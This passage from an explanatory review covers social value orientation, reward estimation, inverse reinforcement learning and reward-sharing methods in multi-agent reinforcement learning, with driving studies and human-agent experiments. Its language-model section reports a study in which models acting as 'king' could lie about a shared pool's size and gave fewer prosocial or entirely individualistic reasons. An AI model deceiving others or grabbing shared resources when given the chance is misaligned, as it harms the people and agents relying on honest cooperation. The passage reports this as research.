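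The published figures suggest that too many agents were pulling the lever. In all eight policy-update runs, the poorest agent lost one point per episode, so somebody was always pulling. If all five agents pull, the door opens but nobody is free to leave, and the total is −5. A mixture of successful groups and groups with too many pullers would produce roughly the reported average of 4.7. By contrast, the average of 14.9 with true rewards is what we would expect if seven groups reached 17 and the eighth never pulled.

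An agent has a strong incentive to pull once others are doing their part. If two peers are pulling and two are at the door, a third puller loses 1 point and raises its peers' mean by 5, which is worthwhile for an ordinary weighted-sum agent above 11.3°. But a lone puller loses a point without helping anyone, so a group in which nobody pulls is stable at every angle below 90°. As in the stag hunt, whether the group ends up cooperating depends largely on how learning starts.

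### More apples or a fairer division

The other preferences show that true rewards can produce more apples in Cleanup while leaving some agents with nothing.

| Preference in Cleanup | Source of peers' rewards | Total apples | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Estimates in the reward | 1,512 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Estimates in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 |
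| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

Among benevolent agents whose reward included their peers' true rewards, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. Benevolent agents that used estimates of their peers' rewards divided the cleaning and apples in the same way, so replacing true rewards with estimates doesn't by itself make the division fairer.

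The inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead produced about 12% less than the most productive group, but each ate about a fifth of the apples. They also shared the cleaning fairly evenly. The two lowest earners did 51% of it, compared with 40% under an equal split.

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards hindered inequity-averse agents. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, so a strong penalty for being ahead makes it stop eating. Agents with this penalty harvested nothing in the tuning runs, so tuning led to a weak penalty.

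However, the agents with estimates in the table also look ahead, while those with true rewards do not. Looking ahead doubled the return of the inequity-averse agents with estimates, so without it they produced fewer apples than those with true rewards. The advantage in the five-agent game therefore seems to come from looking ahead, which might also help agents with true rewards.

The results for other group sizes are less consistent. With three agents, true rewards gave 820 apples and estimates with the look-ahead gave 664. With seven, estimates *without* the look-ahead gave 1,069 and true rewards only 345. Since the estimates are nearly exact, such a large difference is surprising. It may come from tuning, which selected a penalty for being ahead that was more than three times as strong in the version with estimates.

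Inequity aversion did poorly when applied in the policy update, with 590 apples in Cleanup and no escapes in Escape Room. In that version, being ahead of a peer only shifts weight between scores and never lowers the agent's reward, so the agent has no reason to avoid getting ahead.

### Restraint in Commons Harvest

In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents collected 657 apples in total when they used true rewards and 416 when they used estimates in the policy update. But one agent took about 560 of the 657. The poorest agent got less than one apple with true rewards and 8.5 with estimates, both fewer than the 28 that the poorest agent got in a selfish group.

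The agents using estimates learned restraint, eating their apples at step 195 of the episode on average, while selfish agents ate theirs at step 46. When an agent strips a patch, it expects less from its peers' positions, the peers' scores become negative, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat the action.

Some of the gap may come from a poor reward model, and a better one might recover more of the benefit of true rewards. In this game, the reward model used image features that the network had learned for choosing actions, and the 50-point loss from being hit by a beam dominated the reward model's training.

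Inequity aversion with true rewards had an average return of −1,935 because agents fired at peers that were ahead. With estimates and the look-ahead, the return was 271. The tuned penalty was weaker in that version, so the higher return is not good evidence that the estimates themselves prevented the fighting.

### Taking turns at the lever

In Escape Room, benevolent agents with true rewards and inequity-averse agents with estimates in the reward both reached the full 17 points. Benevolent agents with estimates in the policy update reached 15.7. But in every successful group, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode and the same two left.

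To spread the burden, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running average of everyone's returns over many episodes. An agent knows its own returns and estimates its peers'. If its average has been higher than theirs, the training program gives its gains less weight. Among inequity-averse agents that used estimates, this raised the poorest agent's average return from −1 to 1.27, and the agents shared the lever in all eight runs. Their total return fell from 17 to about 13.

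The agents lost those points because they chose independently, with no way to agree on who should pull next. With five agents each pulling 35% of the time at the first step, exactly three pull in only 18% of episodes, which matches what happened. Replacing the private ledgers with a shared record of true returns made almost no difference in a related test (13.52 against 13.49), because the agents already knew well enough who had been pulling.

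### When agents see only part of the map

Mohamed and colleagues repeated Cleanup and Commons Harvest with a 15 by 15 window. Benevolent agents that used estimated rewards in the policy update still cooperated. In Cleanup, they collected about 1,280 apples without memory in their networks, roughly as many as before, and 1,725 with it. Agents that used true rewards collected about 1,900 without memory and 2,196 with it, but the poorest agent got nothing in either case. In Commons Harvest, the agents using estimates collected 646 apples without memory, compared with 187 for selfish agents.

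The inequity-averse agents, which had shared the work evenly in Cleanup, now earned nothing without memory and about 400 apples with it. Their estimates of peers' current rewards were as accurate as before, so Mohamed and colleagues tested whether the look-ahead was responsible.

| Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup, partial view, no memory | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rewards | 111 | 0 |
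| True rewards | 573 | 0 |

The look-ahead ruined cooperation with either source of rewards. A reward model only has to recognize an event such as eating an apple, which looks the same everywhere. To judge a peer's future, the agent has to estimate the value of a small window from a part of the map it may never have visited. An agent that spends its time in the orchard, for example, may have little idea what to expect at the far end of the river. It then perceives a gap between itself and the peer that doesn't exist, and inequity aversion makes it act on that gap. In the policy update, the same mistakes only add noise to the scores.

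Removing the look-ahead recovered only a small part of the original 1,353 apples, so the look-ahead can't be the only difficulty. Each agent also still received its peers' own windows during training, so the experiments do not show whether an agent can judge its peers from what it sees in its own window.

### When an apple is not worth the same to everyone

The method assumes that every agent gets the same reward for the same event. If this is false, the agent's estimate of what *it* would have earned may differ from what the peer earned.

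To test this, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup and 1 point to the others. An agent that values apples at 1 then estimates a reward of 1 whenever a peer eats an apple, even if the peer got 2. The agents still cooperated, and the poorest agent did better with estimates under every preference.

| Return of the poorest agent | True rewards | Estimates |
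|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 101 |
| Inequity aversion | 117 | 224 |
| SVO | 16 | 121 |

The agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so they ended up with about twice the return, even when agents could see each other's true rewards. Since the agents that could see the difference in value didn't act on it, the experiment can't show what agents lose when they can't see it. Mohamed and colleagues suggest a harder test, using agents that see true rewards and are strongly averse to being ahead.

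Counting every apple equally resembles the range scaling of Demir and colleagues, and it can hide real inequality in the same way.

Errors could be worse when agents have different reward functions. In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, agents have different favourite colours. A benevolent agent that prefers red would estimate that red berries are also worth more to a peer that prefers blue, and might replant the peer's blue bushes in red to help it. Mohamed and colleagues did not test agents that get rewards for different events, and they acknowledge that a model of one's own reward can't handle such agents.

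### What agents still need from their peers

The agents still need every peer's observations and actions throughout training, in a format their own networks can use. This is easy when one program simulates identical agents, but two carmakers whose cars have different sensors would have to convert their data as well as share it. Computation also grows with the square of the group size, because each agent evaluates every peer's experience separately.

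An agent might instead guess what a peer sees. Kong and colleagues trained a network to simulate a peer's observation from the agent's own observation and the peer's identity. They trained it to produce observations that predict the peer's actual next action and stay close to what the agent itself sees. They used the network to decide how much reward to give each peer and did not test it as a source of reward estimates. An agent using it for that purpose would still need the peer's actions, and it could not reliably guess whether a distant peer had just eaten an apple.

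An agent could also use a visible signal from its peer instead of the peer's full observation. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents that each had to keep their energy near a set level. One could fetch food and eat it or carry it to the other, which was trapped. Each agent displayed five numbers that depended on its energy, much as a face may show hunger. The free agent learned a decoder that inferred its own energy from its own display, then applied it to its partner's display.

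The agent used this information in one of three ways. When the partner's state was only an extra input to its policy, the agent did not learn to help, and the pair survived for about 350 steps. When half of the partner's estimated need counted towards the agent's own need, the agent learned to help, and the pair survived for about 2,150 steps. When the agent used both the input and the shared need, the pair survived for 2,600 to 2,800 steps. The method assumes that both agents turn energy into a display in exactly the same way, much as Mohamed and colleagues assume a shared reward function.

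### Earlier agents that put themselves in another's place

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, used an agent's own values to judge others several years earlier. Their aim was to stop a robot from harming bystanders that its designer had left out of the reward function. The robot learns the value of each situation for itself, then imagines swapping places with the other agent and values the swapped situation in the same way. It chooses actions by a weighted average:

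β · own value + (1 − β) · value after swapping places

The number β sets how selfish the robot is. A β of 0.5 roughly corresponds to an SVO angle of 45°, and 0.25 to about 72°.

In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. Either could harm the other in a collision, depending on their positions. Harming the cat removed the only danger in the room, so a selfish robot had a reason to do it. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but took longer to learn to survive.

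In the other test, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. Each earned 1 point for their first battery, 0.9 for their second, and so on. Their rewards were most equal at β = 0.5. This fits the weighted-sum form, which maximises the total reward for two agents at 45°. Because each additional battery is worth less, a split of five and four is worth 7.4 points in total, while one collector with all nine would get 5.4.

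These were small demonstrations, with five runs per setting and only one other agent. Bussmann and colleagues programmed the swap by hand, and it worked even when the cat was outside the robot's view. They recognized that some of one agent's rewards don't apply to another. A fall may harm both a robot and a cat, but only the robot benefits from being plugged into a wall.

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the assumption that others value the same things as the observer. In its example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice sees another person enjoying liquorice. The observer can understand that pleasure by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

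EMOTE does something similar in three steps:

1. A network alters the other agent's observation as little as possible, until the learning agent would choose the action that the other agent actually took.
2. The learning agent uses its own value function to judge the altered observation.
3. It infers the other agent's reward from how this value changes from one step to the next.

In a game where agents collected pellets of different colours, the network learned to repaint the other agent's pellets in the learning agent's colour and often turned the learning agent's own pellets into bare floor. The inferred rewards could then influence how the learning agent treated the other. In one test, where only the learning agent could open a door to free the other agent, a selfish agent opened it in 44% of games, while the two versions of EMOTE opened it in 99% and 83%. In a game where the agents could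 harm each other, the learning agent's rate of harming the other fell from 50% to 24% and 17% with the two versions of EMOTE.

EMOTE still needs the other agent's observations and actions. It also needs the two agents' goals to correspond in some way, so it would struggle if one agent's goal were to collect objects and the other's were only to explore. Senadeera and colleagues also assume that the other agent follows a fixed policy. In Cleanup or Harvest, all the agents learn at once, so an agent using EMOTE would have to keep revising its estimate of its peers' rewards as their behaviour changed.

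## Inferring rewards and orientations from behaviour

An agent can try to infer a peer's reward by looking for one that would explain the peer's choices. It needs to do this when the peer's reward may differ from its own, because it then can't use its own reward as a model of the peer's. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), since ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

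### From choices to rewards

A typical method has four steps:

1. Record the situations the peer faced and what it did in each.
2. List the events that might matter to it, such as eating a red berry, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them.
3. Guess the weights and compute how an agent with that reward would behave.
4. Adjust the weights until the computed behaviour resembles the recorded behaviour.

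Real agents make mistakes, so many versions assume that a peer chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of that option's total reward. If a peer picks a red berry over an equally close blue one nine times out of ten, the estimated difference in reward is ln 9, or about 2.2 points. If another peer picks red six times out of ten, the estimate is about 0.4 points. But the second peer may prefer red just as strongly and make more mistakes. The estimate also gives only the difference in reward, so the first peer's berries could be worth 2.2 and 0 points or 12.2 and 10.

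These gaps matter for SVO. Both formulas need the agents' rewards in a common unit, and the target-angle formula also needs to know where zero is, but an agent can't infer either from a peer's choices.

Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for the general problem that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. They proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the peer's actual reward may not have this property.

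The ambiguity is worse with several agents. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) gives the example of two players in a stag hunt who always hunt together. Their behaviour implies only that neither would gain by gathering while the other hunts. The rewards for every other outcome could be anything, because the players never reach them. In one game that fits the observations, hunting is best whatever the partner does. In another, it is also stable for one player to hunt while the other gathers. An agent predicting how these players would treat a new partner could be badly wrong.

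Freihaut and Ramponi's solution is to model the players as slightly random, which gives the game a single equilibrium. Two other papers are also cautious about recovering one true reward. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which behaviour identifies the reward, and otherwise reports the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers several agents' rewards from recordings of social behaviour and presents them as a representative set, without claiming that it is the true one.

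### A considerate driver or a relaxed one

Social preferences add another difficulty. A driver who gives way may care about the other driver, or may simply not be in a hurry.

Suppose a driver can slow down to let another car merge, which saves the merging driver 2 seconds. One driver is relaxed and selfish, with an angle of 0°. This driver loses half a point for each second of delay and gains 1 point from having more space in front. Another driver is considerate, with an angle of 45°. This driver loses 1 point for each second of delay, gains nothing from the extra space, and values the merging driver's time as much as their own.

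Both drivers give way whenever it delays them by less than 2 seconds. The table shows the longest delay each would accept in this and other situations.

| Situation | Relaxed, selfish driver | Considerate driver |
|---|---|---|
| The merging driver saves 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| The same, but the driver is late and their own time is worth twice as much | 1 second | 1 second |
| The merging driver saves 6 seconds | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |
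| Nobody is merging, but the driver could still leave a gap | 2 seconds | 0 seconds |

Watching the drivers when they are late doesn't help, because both become less patient in the same way. An observer has to see situations where the benefit to the *other* driver changes or disappears. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) supports this approach for a single agent, proving that an observer who can choose the agent's environments needs only a small number of them to recover its reward as fully as is theoretically possible. A car on a public road can't arrange such experiments, so it has to wait for informative situations to occur.

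Even perfect experiments can't show whether a driver is selfish or considerate without some assumption about what a selfish driver may enjoy. A selfish driver whose own reward equalled r · cos θ + m · sin θ would behave exactly like a considerate driver in every situation. The observer can tell the two apart only by ruling out such rewards in advance, for example by assuming that nobody directly enjoys saving a stranger's time.

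For the same reason, IRL tends to recover a peer's *effective* reward, which is what the peer's choices maximise. Using effective rewards in SVO distorts the weight agents give one another. It can also lead agents to mistake generosity for enjoyment. For example, an agent that cares about an altruist in Cleanup might conclude that the altruist enjoys cleaning and leave it the whole river to clean.

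Researchers have dealt with this in two main ways. Some estimate the peer's orientation by assuming they know its reward, while others estimate its reward by assuming it is selfish.

### Estimating drivers' orientations

Research on driving mostly takes the first approach. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used the weighted-sum form to predict how human drivers would behave when cars merged onto a busy highway. They learned reward functions from recordings of US Highway 101 with IRL. Such rewards can depend on delay, comfort, progress and the distance between cars. They then estimated each driver's angle as follows:

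1. For each candidate angle, compute the path the driver would take if every driver maximised their own utility given what the others do.
2. Compare these paths with the driver's actual movements, and give more weight to angles whose paths are closer.
3. Use the most likely angle to predict what the driver will do next, and repeat as the cars move.

They tested the method on 92 merges. The baseline treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes.

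| Model of the drivers | Squared error in predicted position, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| No interaction (baseline) | 1.000 |
| Interacting, all selfish | 0.947 |
| Interacting, best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Interacting, angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

Schwarting and colleagues report a 25% reduction in prediction error. Part of this comes from modelling interaction at all, and the reduction compared with the selfish model is about 20%. Adding one number per driver is useful, but the improvement doesn't show that the number measures concern for others. The comparison doesn't include selfish drivers who differ in how hurried they are, and estimating each driver's hurry might also have improved the predictions.

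The estimates also changed faster than one would expect of a personality trait. In one merge, the driver already in the lane looked selfish after two seconds. That driver looked more prosocial after five seconds, when dropping back, and selfish again once the other car had merged. In the study by Murphy and colleagues, people's slider scores barely changed over a week. The angle estimated from driving seems to describe what a driver is doing at the moment more than a lasting trait.

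Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others (p < 0.002). A difference in reward, rather than in orientation, could also produce this result, because a driver whose lane is about to end has more to lose by waiting.

In a simulation where the other driver's true angle was 80°, the estimate was inaccurate at first, became accurate when the two cars had to negotiate the merge, and became inaccurate again afterwards. When a driver's actions don't affect anyone else, every angle predicts the same behaviour, so the method can't identify the right one.

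### Newer work on driving

Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, keep a probability distribution over each driver's angle and update it as new movements arrive. Their program uses three seconds of motion to predict the next five. On recordings from two American highways, its average error was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.35 for the best earlier method. On German highways, it was 0.24 metres, compared with 0.31. The program also uses a more powerful prediction model and is given the planned path of one of the cars, so orientation accounts for only part of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that the updated estimates of orientation improved accuracy.

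The estimates are harder to accept as measures of altruism. In one merge, a car was moving at about 7 metres per second when the driver of a faster one wanted to enter its lane. The first car stayed slow, and its estimated angle rose to about 135°. On the psychologists' ring, that angle describes a driver who wants to *reduce* their own reward to benefit the other, but a driver held up by slow traffic could have moved in the same way. After the merge, the estimate for the car that had merged also rose towards 135° as it sped up, although speeding up is not an obvious sign of self-sacrifice.

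The choice of rewards may add to the problem. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the social part of the reward should favour safe distances and considerate lane changes. But a cautious selfish driver also wants a safe distance, and the formula would count this caution as concern for others.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) uses a more direct method. It computes a reward for each of two road users from their progress and speed, then takes the arctangent of the ratio of the two rewards. The resulting reward angle can differ from the split a driver wanted, because a driver who slows down gets a larger angle whatever the reason.

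Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, argue that a single angle confuses selfish drivers, who care about themselves and not others, with reckless ones, who care about neither. They add that drivers usually can't see where others are trying to go, so in their model a driver's concern for others covers only their safety and comfort. An extra number sets how much safety and comfort matter compared with the driver's own task. Limiting concern for others in this way greatly reduces what a driver has to infer, since nearly everyone wants to avoid a crash, but it also means that a driver can't take account of another's need to reach an exit, even when the other car is signalling. They used the model to generate simulated traffic and did not test whether it describes real drivers better than a single angle does.

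### Inferring a peer's reward and adding it

In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) took the second approach two years before their work on EMOTE. Their agent sees a peer's situation and actions but not its rewards. It trains a network to predict the peer's next action and treats the network's scores for different actions as the values the peer assigns to them. It estimates the peer's reward for a step as the value of the chosen action minus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. The agent uses these differences to estimate how much each type of event is worth to the peer.

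The agent then learns from a weighted average of its own reward and the peer's inferred reward. The weight on its own reward, β, changes here with the situation, whereas Bussmann and colleagues kept it fixed. β rises when an action would leave the peer much better off than the agent, making the agent more selfish, and falls when the action would leave the peer worse off.

In a version of Pacman, the agent controlled Pacman and could gain points by harming a ghost hunting it. After training, β averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pacman killed. The sympathetic agent harmed the ghost less often than a selfish agent did, and it won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suggest that always avoiding the ghost is a simpler policy to learn.

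In two other games, each agent collected pellets of its own colour, and only the learning agent could open a door that blocked the peer. The learning agent lost 1 point for opening it. A selfish agent had no reason to do so, but the sympathetic agent learned to open the door in both games. The inferred rewards explain how it learned this.

| Event | Peer locked in, all its pellets out of reach | Only one of the peer's pellets behind the door |
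|---|---|---|
| Peer eats a pellet | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Learning agent eats a pellet | −1.7 | −3.3 |
| Door opens (first game) or is open (second game) | 10.8 | −2.3 |

The peer had the same aim in both games, but the inferred rewards differed greatly. In the first game, the method assigned the door itself nine times the value of a pellet, because the peer's prospects improved as soon as the door opened. This estimate was accurate enough for the agent to help in that room, but an agent that used it elsewhere might open doors for a peer even when there was nothing behind them to collect.

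In the second game, the method inferred that the peer disliked the learning agent eating its own pellets. As Senadeera and colleagues made the learning agent more sensitive to differences between the two agents' prospects, it opened the door more often but won less.

Like EMOTE, the method assumes that the peer follows a fixed policy. It also assumes that the peer's reward depends on the same list of events as the agent's own, although the weights can differ. To put both rewards on one scale, the agent adjusts the inferred weights so that their absolute values add up to the same total as its own. Like range scaling, this is a convention that the peer's behaviour can't confirm. The experiments had only one peer, which had no social preferences, so they don't test what happens when the inferred reward already includes concern for others.

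### How people judge agents

People make similar inferences about the agents they play with. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske had 501 participants play Coins with agents that had angles of 0° (selfish) or 45° (prosocial). During training, the selfish agents had learned to take every coin, while the prosocial ones had learned to leave coins of the other player's colour. Half the agents were "steady", and the other half had a "trembling hand" that replaced their chosen action with a random one half the time.

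In the first study, each person played 12 one-minute games and earned 10 cents per point. After every game, they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent seemed. They rated prosocial agents as much warmer than selfish ones and steady agents as more competent than trembling ones (both p < 0.001). One minute of play was therefore enough for people to notice the difference in orientation. But Coins makes this easy, because participants could see who took each coin and knew what it was worth to both players, information that Schwarting and colleagues had to assume.

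The second study added 2 points to every outcome, so that nobody could lose points. In the first two studies, participants said which of two agents they preferred. In the third, each person met one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The table shows how much of the variation in these preferences was explained by participants' own scores and by their ratings of the agents' warmth and competence. The third study used a different measure of fit, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

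| Study | Participants | Explained by score | Explained by ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated preference, ordinary Coins | 101 | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| 2. Stated preference, no losses | 99 | 0.214 | 0.499 |
| 3. Play again or alone | 301 | 0.101 | 0.243 |

Warmth mattered most. In the third study, each extra point of warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would play with the agent again. Competence had no significant effect in that study, and in the first two, people tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent. They preferred the trembling selfish agent to the steady one, perhaps because a less competent opponent takes fewer of their coins.

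Some participants were angry at the selfish agents, and one felt guilty about taking points from an agent that seemed too nice. This is encouraging for designers who worry that people will exploit prosocial agents, though a few written comments can't show how common such restraint is. The study tested only two angles, so it doesn't show whether people can tell a prosocial agent from an altruistic one. The agents also didn't try to infer what the people wanted, which would be harder outside a game with known payoffs.

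### Language models

A deployed language model receives no reward, so its peers have no reward signal to observe. Researchers can still measure how it divides points between itself and others. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) applies the slider test by reading the probability that a model assigns to each of the nine options in each item. Combining these probabilities across the six items gives a probability for every possible score, which shows both the average and the variability of the model's orientation.

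Other researchers assign the orientation in the prompt. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) describes SVO to models and gives each an angle before they play Port of Mars, a game about sharing resources. Models with lower angles rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered. This shows that models can act out an orientation described to them, but not whether they have one when the prompt doesn't assign it.

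A model's apparent orientation can also change with its position in a group. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model shared a renewable pool of money. In some games, one copy was a "king" that could take everything the others had left. Human annotators classified 360 samples of the models' written reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. As king, GPT-4o gave prosocial reasons in 90% of samples, but in only 50% when the king could also lie about the size of the pool. GPT-5's reasons became entirely individualistic in that version. Both are older models, and there were only ten samples for each combination of model, game and role.

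Borah also tested whether the models misunderstood the game. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered all 50 questions about how much an agent could take without shrinking the pool, yet its groups with a king emptied the pool within a round or two, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain that result. But the king had a more profitable opportunity than the others, so greedier behaviour doesn't by itself mean that the king's orientation had changed.

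## Sharing rewards instead of reading them

An agent doesn't have to read or guess a peer's reward if the peer passes on part of it. Li and colleagues used such reward transfers in RESVO, a method in which agents learn roles and social preferences together. In their three-agent example, agent 1 learns from

0.6 · r₁ + 0.2 · r₂ + 0.2 · r₃

An agent could compute this sum by reading its peers' rewards and giving each a weight of 0.2. It gets the same number if it keeps 60% of its own reward and each peer sends it 20% of theirs. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 point, agent 2 earns 5 and agent 3 earns nothing. Agent 1 keeps 0.6 and receives 1 point from agent 2, so it learns from a reward of 1.6 without seeing what agent 2 earned.

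If every agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among its peers, each learns from s · r + (1 − s) · m, where r is its own original reward and m is the mean of its peers' original rewards. Apart from the overall scale, this is the weighted-sum form with tan θ = (1 − s)/s. If agents keep half their reward, θ is 45°, and if they keep 60%, it is 33.7°.

The transfer hides agent 2's reward only while agent 1 doesn't know the percentage. If agent 1 knows that it receives 20%, it can divide the 1 it received by 0.2 and find that agent 2's reward was 5. Li and colleagues say that recipients can't see the percentages. But RESVO describes each agent's role by the percentages it receives, and the agent's policy takes this description as an input. The recipient's network therefore contains the information needed to work out the reward.

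### The giver sets the weight

In ordinary SVO, the designer chooses how much weight an agent gives its peers' rewards, and the peers give up none of their own reward in return. With transfers, an agent weights a peer's reward by the share that the peer transfers to it, so the agent becomes selfish again if its peers stop transferring.

A selfish agent may still gain by giving away some of its reward. Suppose an agent in Cleanup can collect 10 apples if nobody cleans the river and 100 if a peer does. If sending the peer 20% of its reward gets the peer to clean, the agent keeps the equivalent of 80 apples instead of 10.

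Agents share losses in the same way. An agent that loses 50 points to a punishment beam and shares 20% of its reward passes on a loss of 10 points. This gives the recipient a reason to protect the sender, but also a reason to refuse the transfer. Kong and colleagues leave open what would happen if agents could refuse.

### Learned roles in Cleanup

RESVO learns the percentages in three steps:

1. The agents play. At each step, every agent's sharing function uses its own observation and its peers' actions to set the percentage for each recipient.
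2. Each agent updates its policy using the total reward it received.
3. The agents play again with the new policies, and each adjusts its sharing function in the direction that would have raised its own extrinsic reward.

The designer also chooses a number of roles, and a penalty pushes the table of percentages towards that many independent patterns.

In RESVO, an agent can send part of its reward to a peer and still keep all of it, because the percentages need not add up to 100. The sharing function also learns from extrinsic reward alone, which doesn't fall when the agent shares. RESVO therefore doesn't show that agents would share if doing so reduced their own reward.

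The method also needs far more information than SVO, which needs one number per step. To adjust a sharing function, the training program calculates how a transferred reward changed each recipient's policy, so it needs access to the recipients' networks. An owner who won't disclose rewards is unlikely to agree to give that access.

In Cleanup with two agents, one agent learned to clean and the other to collect apples, and the collector kept giving the cleaner some of its reward. With ten agents on a larger map, RESVO earned about twice as much reward as LIO, an earlier method in which agents learn to give one another rewards without reducing their own. Li and colleagues ran this test ten times. Two roles worked best, and three or four did nearly as well, but performance fell sharply when the number of roles was much too high or too low. The designer therefore has to know roughly how the work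 should be divided.

In a three-agent Escape Room, the agents pulling the lever paid the one that left through the door, even though it was the only one with a large reward. The payments almost stopped once the roles had settled. They also faded in the repeated prisoner's dilemma after both agents had learned to cooperate. Li and colleagues regard this as an advantage because continuing payments add noise to learning. But without payments, the original rewards again favor defection, so cooperation may depend more on policies that have settled into fixed roles than on any lasting incentive.

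### Sharing for the group's return

*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents LToS, a method in which each agent divides all of its reward between itself and its neighbours, so sharing does not change the total. Each agent has one policy for dividing its reward, trained to increase the whole group's return, and another for choosing actions, trained on the agent's reward after sharing.

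One of the three tests of LToS was a corridor version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents could race for a shared goal in the middle or each walk further to a goal of their own. Selfish agents raced and averaged about 0.5 points. LToS agents learned to use separate goals, which brought them close to the maximum of 1. Early in training, one agent gave the other its entire reward, which removed the incentive to race.

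In the second setting, 20 agents looked for food. Eating earned 1 point and attacking another agent earned 2, but the victim lost 4. In the third, each agent controlled the traffic lights at one intersection, and its reward fell as the queues there grew. The table compares LToS with two versions of the same learning method, one without sharing and one with fixed shares.

| Setting | No sharing | Fixed shares | Learned shares | Estimated best possible |
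|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food: reward per step (higher is better) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, simulated grid: red lights per car and intersection (lower is better) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Traffic, part of Shenzhen: same measure | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.50 |

Fixed shares helped little, so most of the improvement came from adjusting the shares to the situation. In the simulated grid, most intersections kept less of their own reward during the two rush periods, when a queue at one intersection was more likely to affect the next.

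LToS did badly in Cleanup when Li and colleagues tested it with two agents, neither of which did much cleaning. Yi and colleagues had not tested LToS in that game, and Li and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, but they used published code and settings tuned for such games.

A selfish owner would have little reason to install a sharing policy that serves the whole group, so LToS is better suited to a city's traffic lights than to competing companies. LToS also gives each agent's action policy the percentage of reward that each neighbour is sending. If the payments arrive separately, the agent can work out each neighbour's reward from that percentage and the payment.

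### Paying peers whose actions helped

In LASE, the method of Kong and colleagues, each agent decides for itself whom to pay, and what it gives is subtracted from its own reward. The share that agent i sends to peer j depends on how much better j's action was for i than i had expected:

share = (Q − expected Q) / [(N − 1) · (highest Q − lowest Q)]

Q is agent i's estimate of its own future reward, given what every agent has just done. The expected, highest and lowest values of Q come from replacing j's action with each alternative while keeping the other agents' actions fixed. N is the number of agents. If the result is negative, agent i sends nothing.

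Suppose that in a group of four, agent i expects 10 points if j cleans and 4 if j picks apples. It thinks there is a 25% chance that j will clean, so its expected value is 5.5. If j cleans, i gives j 4.5/(3 · 6), or 25%, of i's reward. If i had been 90% sure that j would clean, the share would have been only 3.3%. The rule therefore gives a larger share for unexpected help than for reliable help, which could be a weakness in a game where somebody has to clean all the time.

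The prisoner's dilemma shows this problem. In the version Kong and colleagues used, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets −0.2. With two players, the rule reduces to sending a cooperator a share equal to 1 minus its expected probability of cooperating, and sending a defector nothing.

If both agents cooperate five times out of six, each sends one sixth of its reward to a cooperator. Against a cooperator, an agent that cooperates keeps 5/6 from its own reward and receives 1/6 from its partner, for a total of 1. An agent that defects earns 1.2 and keeps five sixths of it, which is also 1. Against a defector, both choices earn 0. Neither agent gains by changing its behaviour at this cooperation rate of about 83%, and at higher rates the gifts are too small to deter defection. Agents trained in the repeated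 game cooperated somewhat more often, about 93% of the time, while selfish agents always defected.

LASE agents also came close to the highest possible total reward in a sequential stag hunt and in a snow-clearing game, where an agent loses 4 points for clearing a snowdrift and every agent gets 6. The next table shows total rewards in larger versions of Cleanup and the snow-clearing game, each with eight agents.

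| Game | LASE | Inequity aversion | LIO | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 56.5 | 20.8 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Snow clearing | 232.6 | 227.8 | 20.3 | 135.0 |

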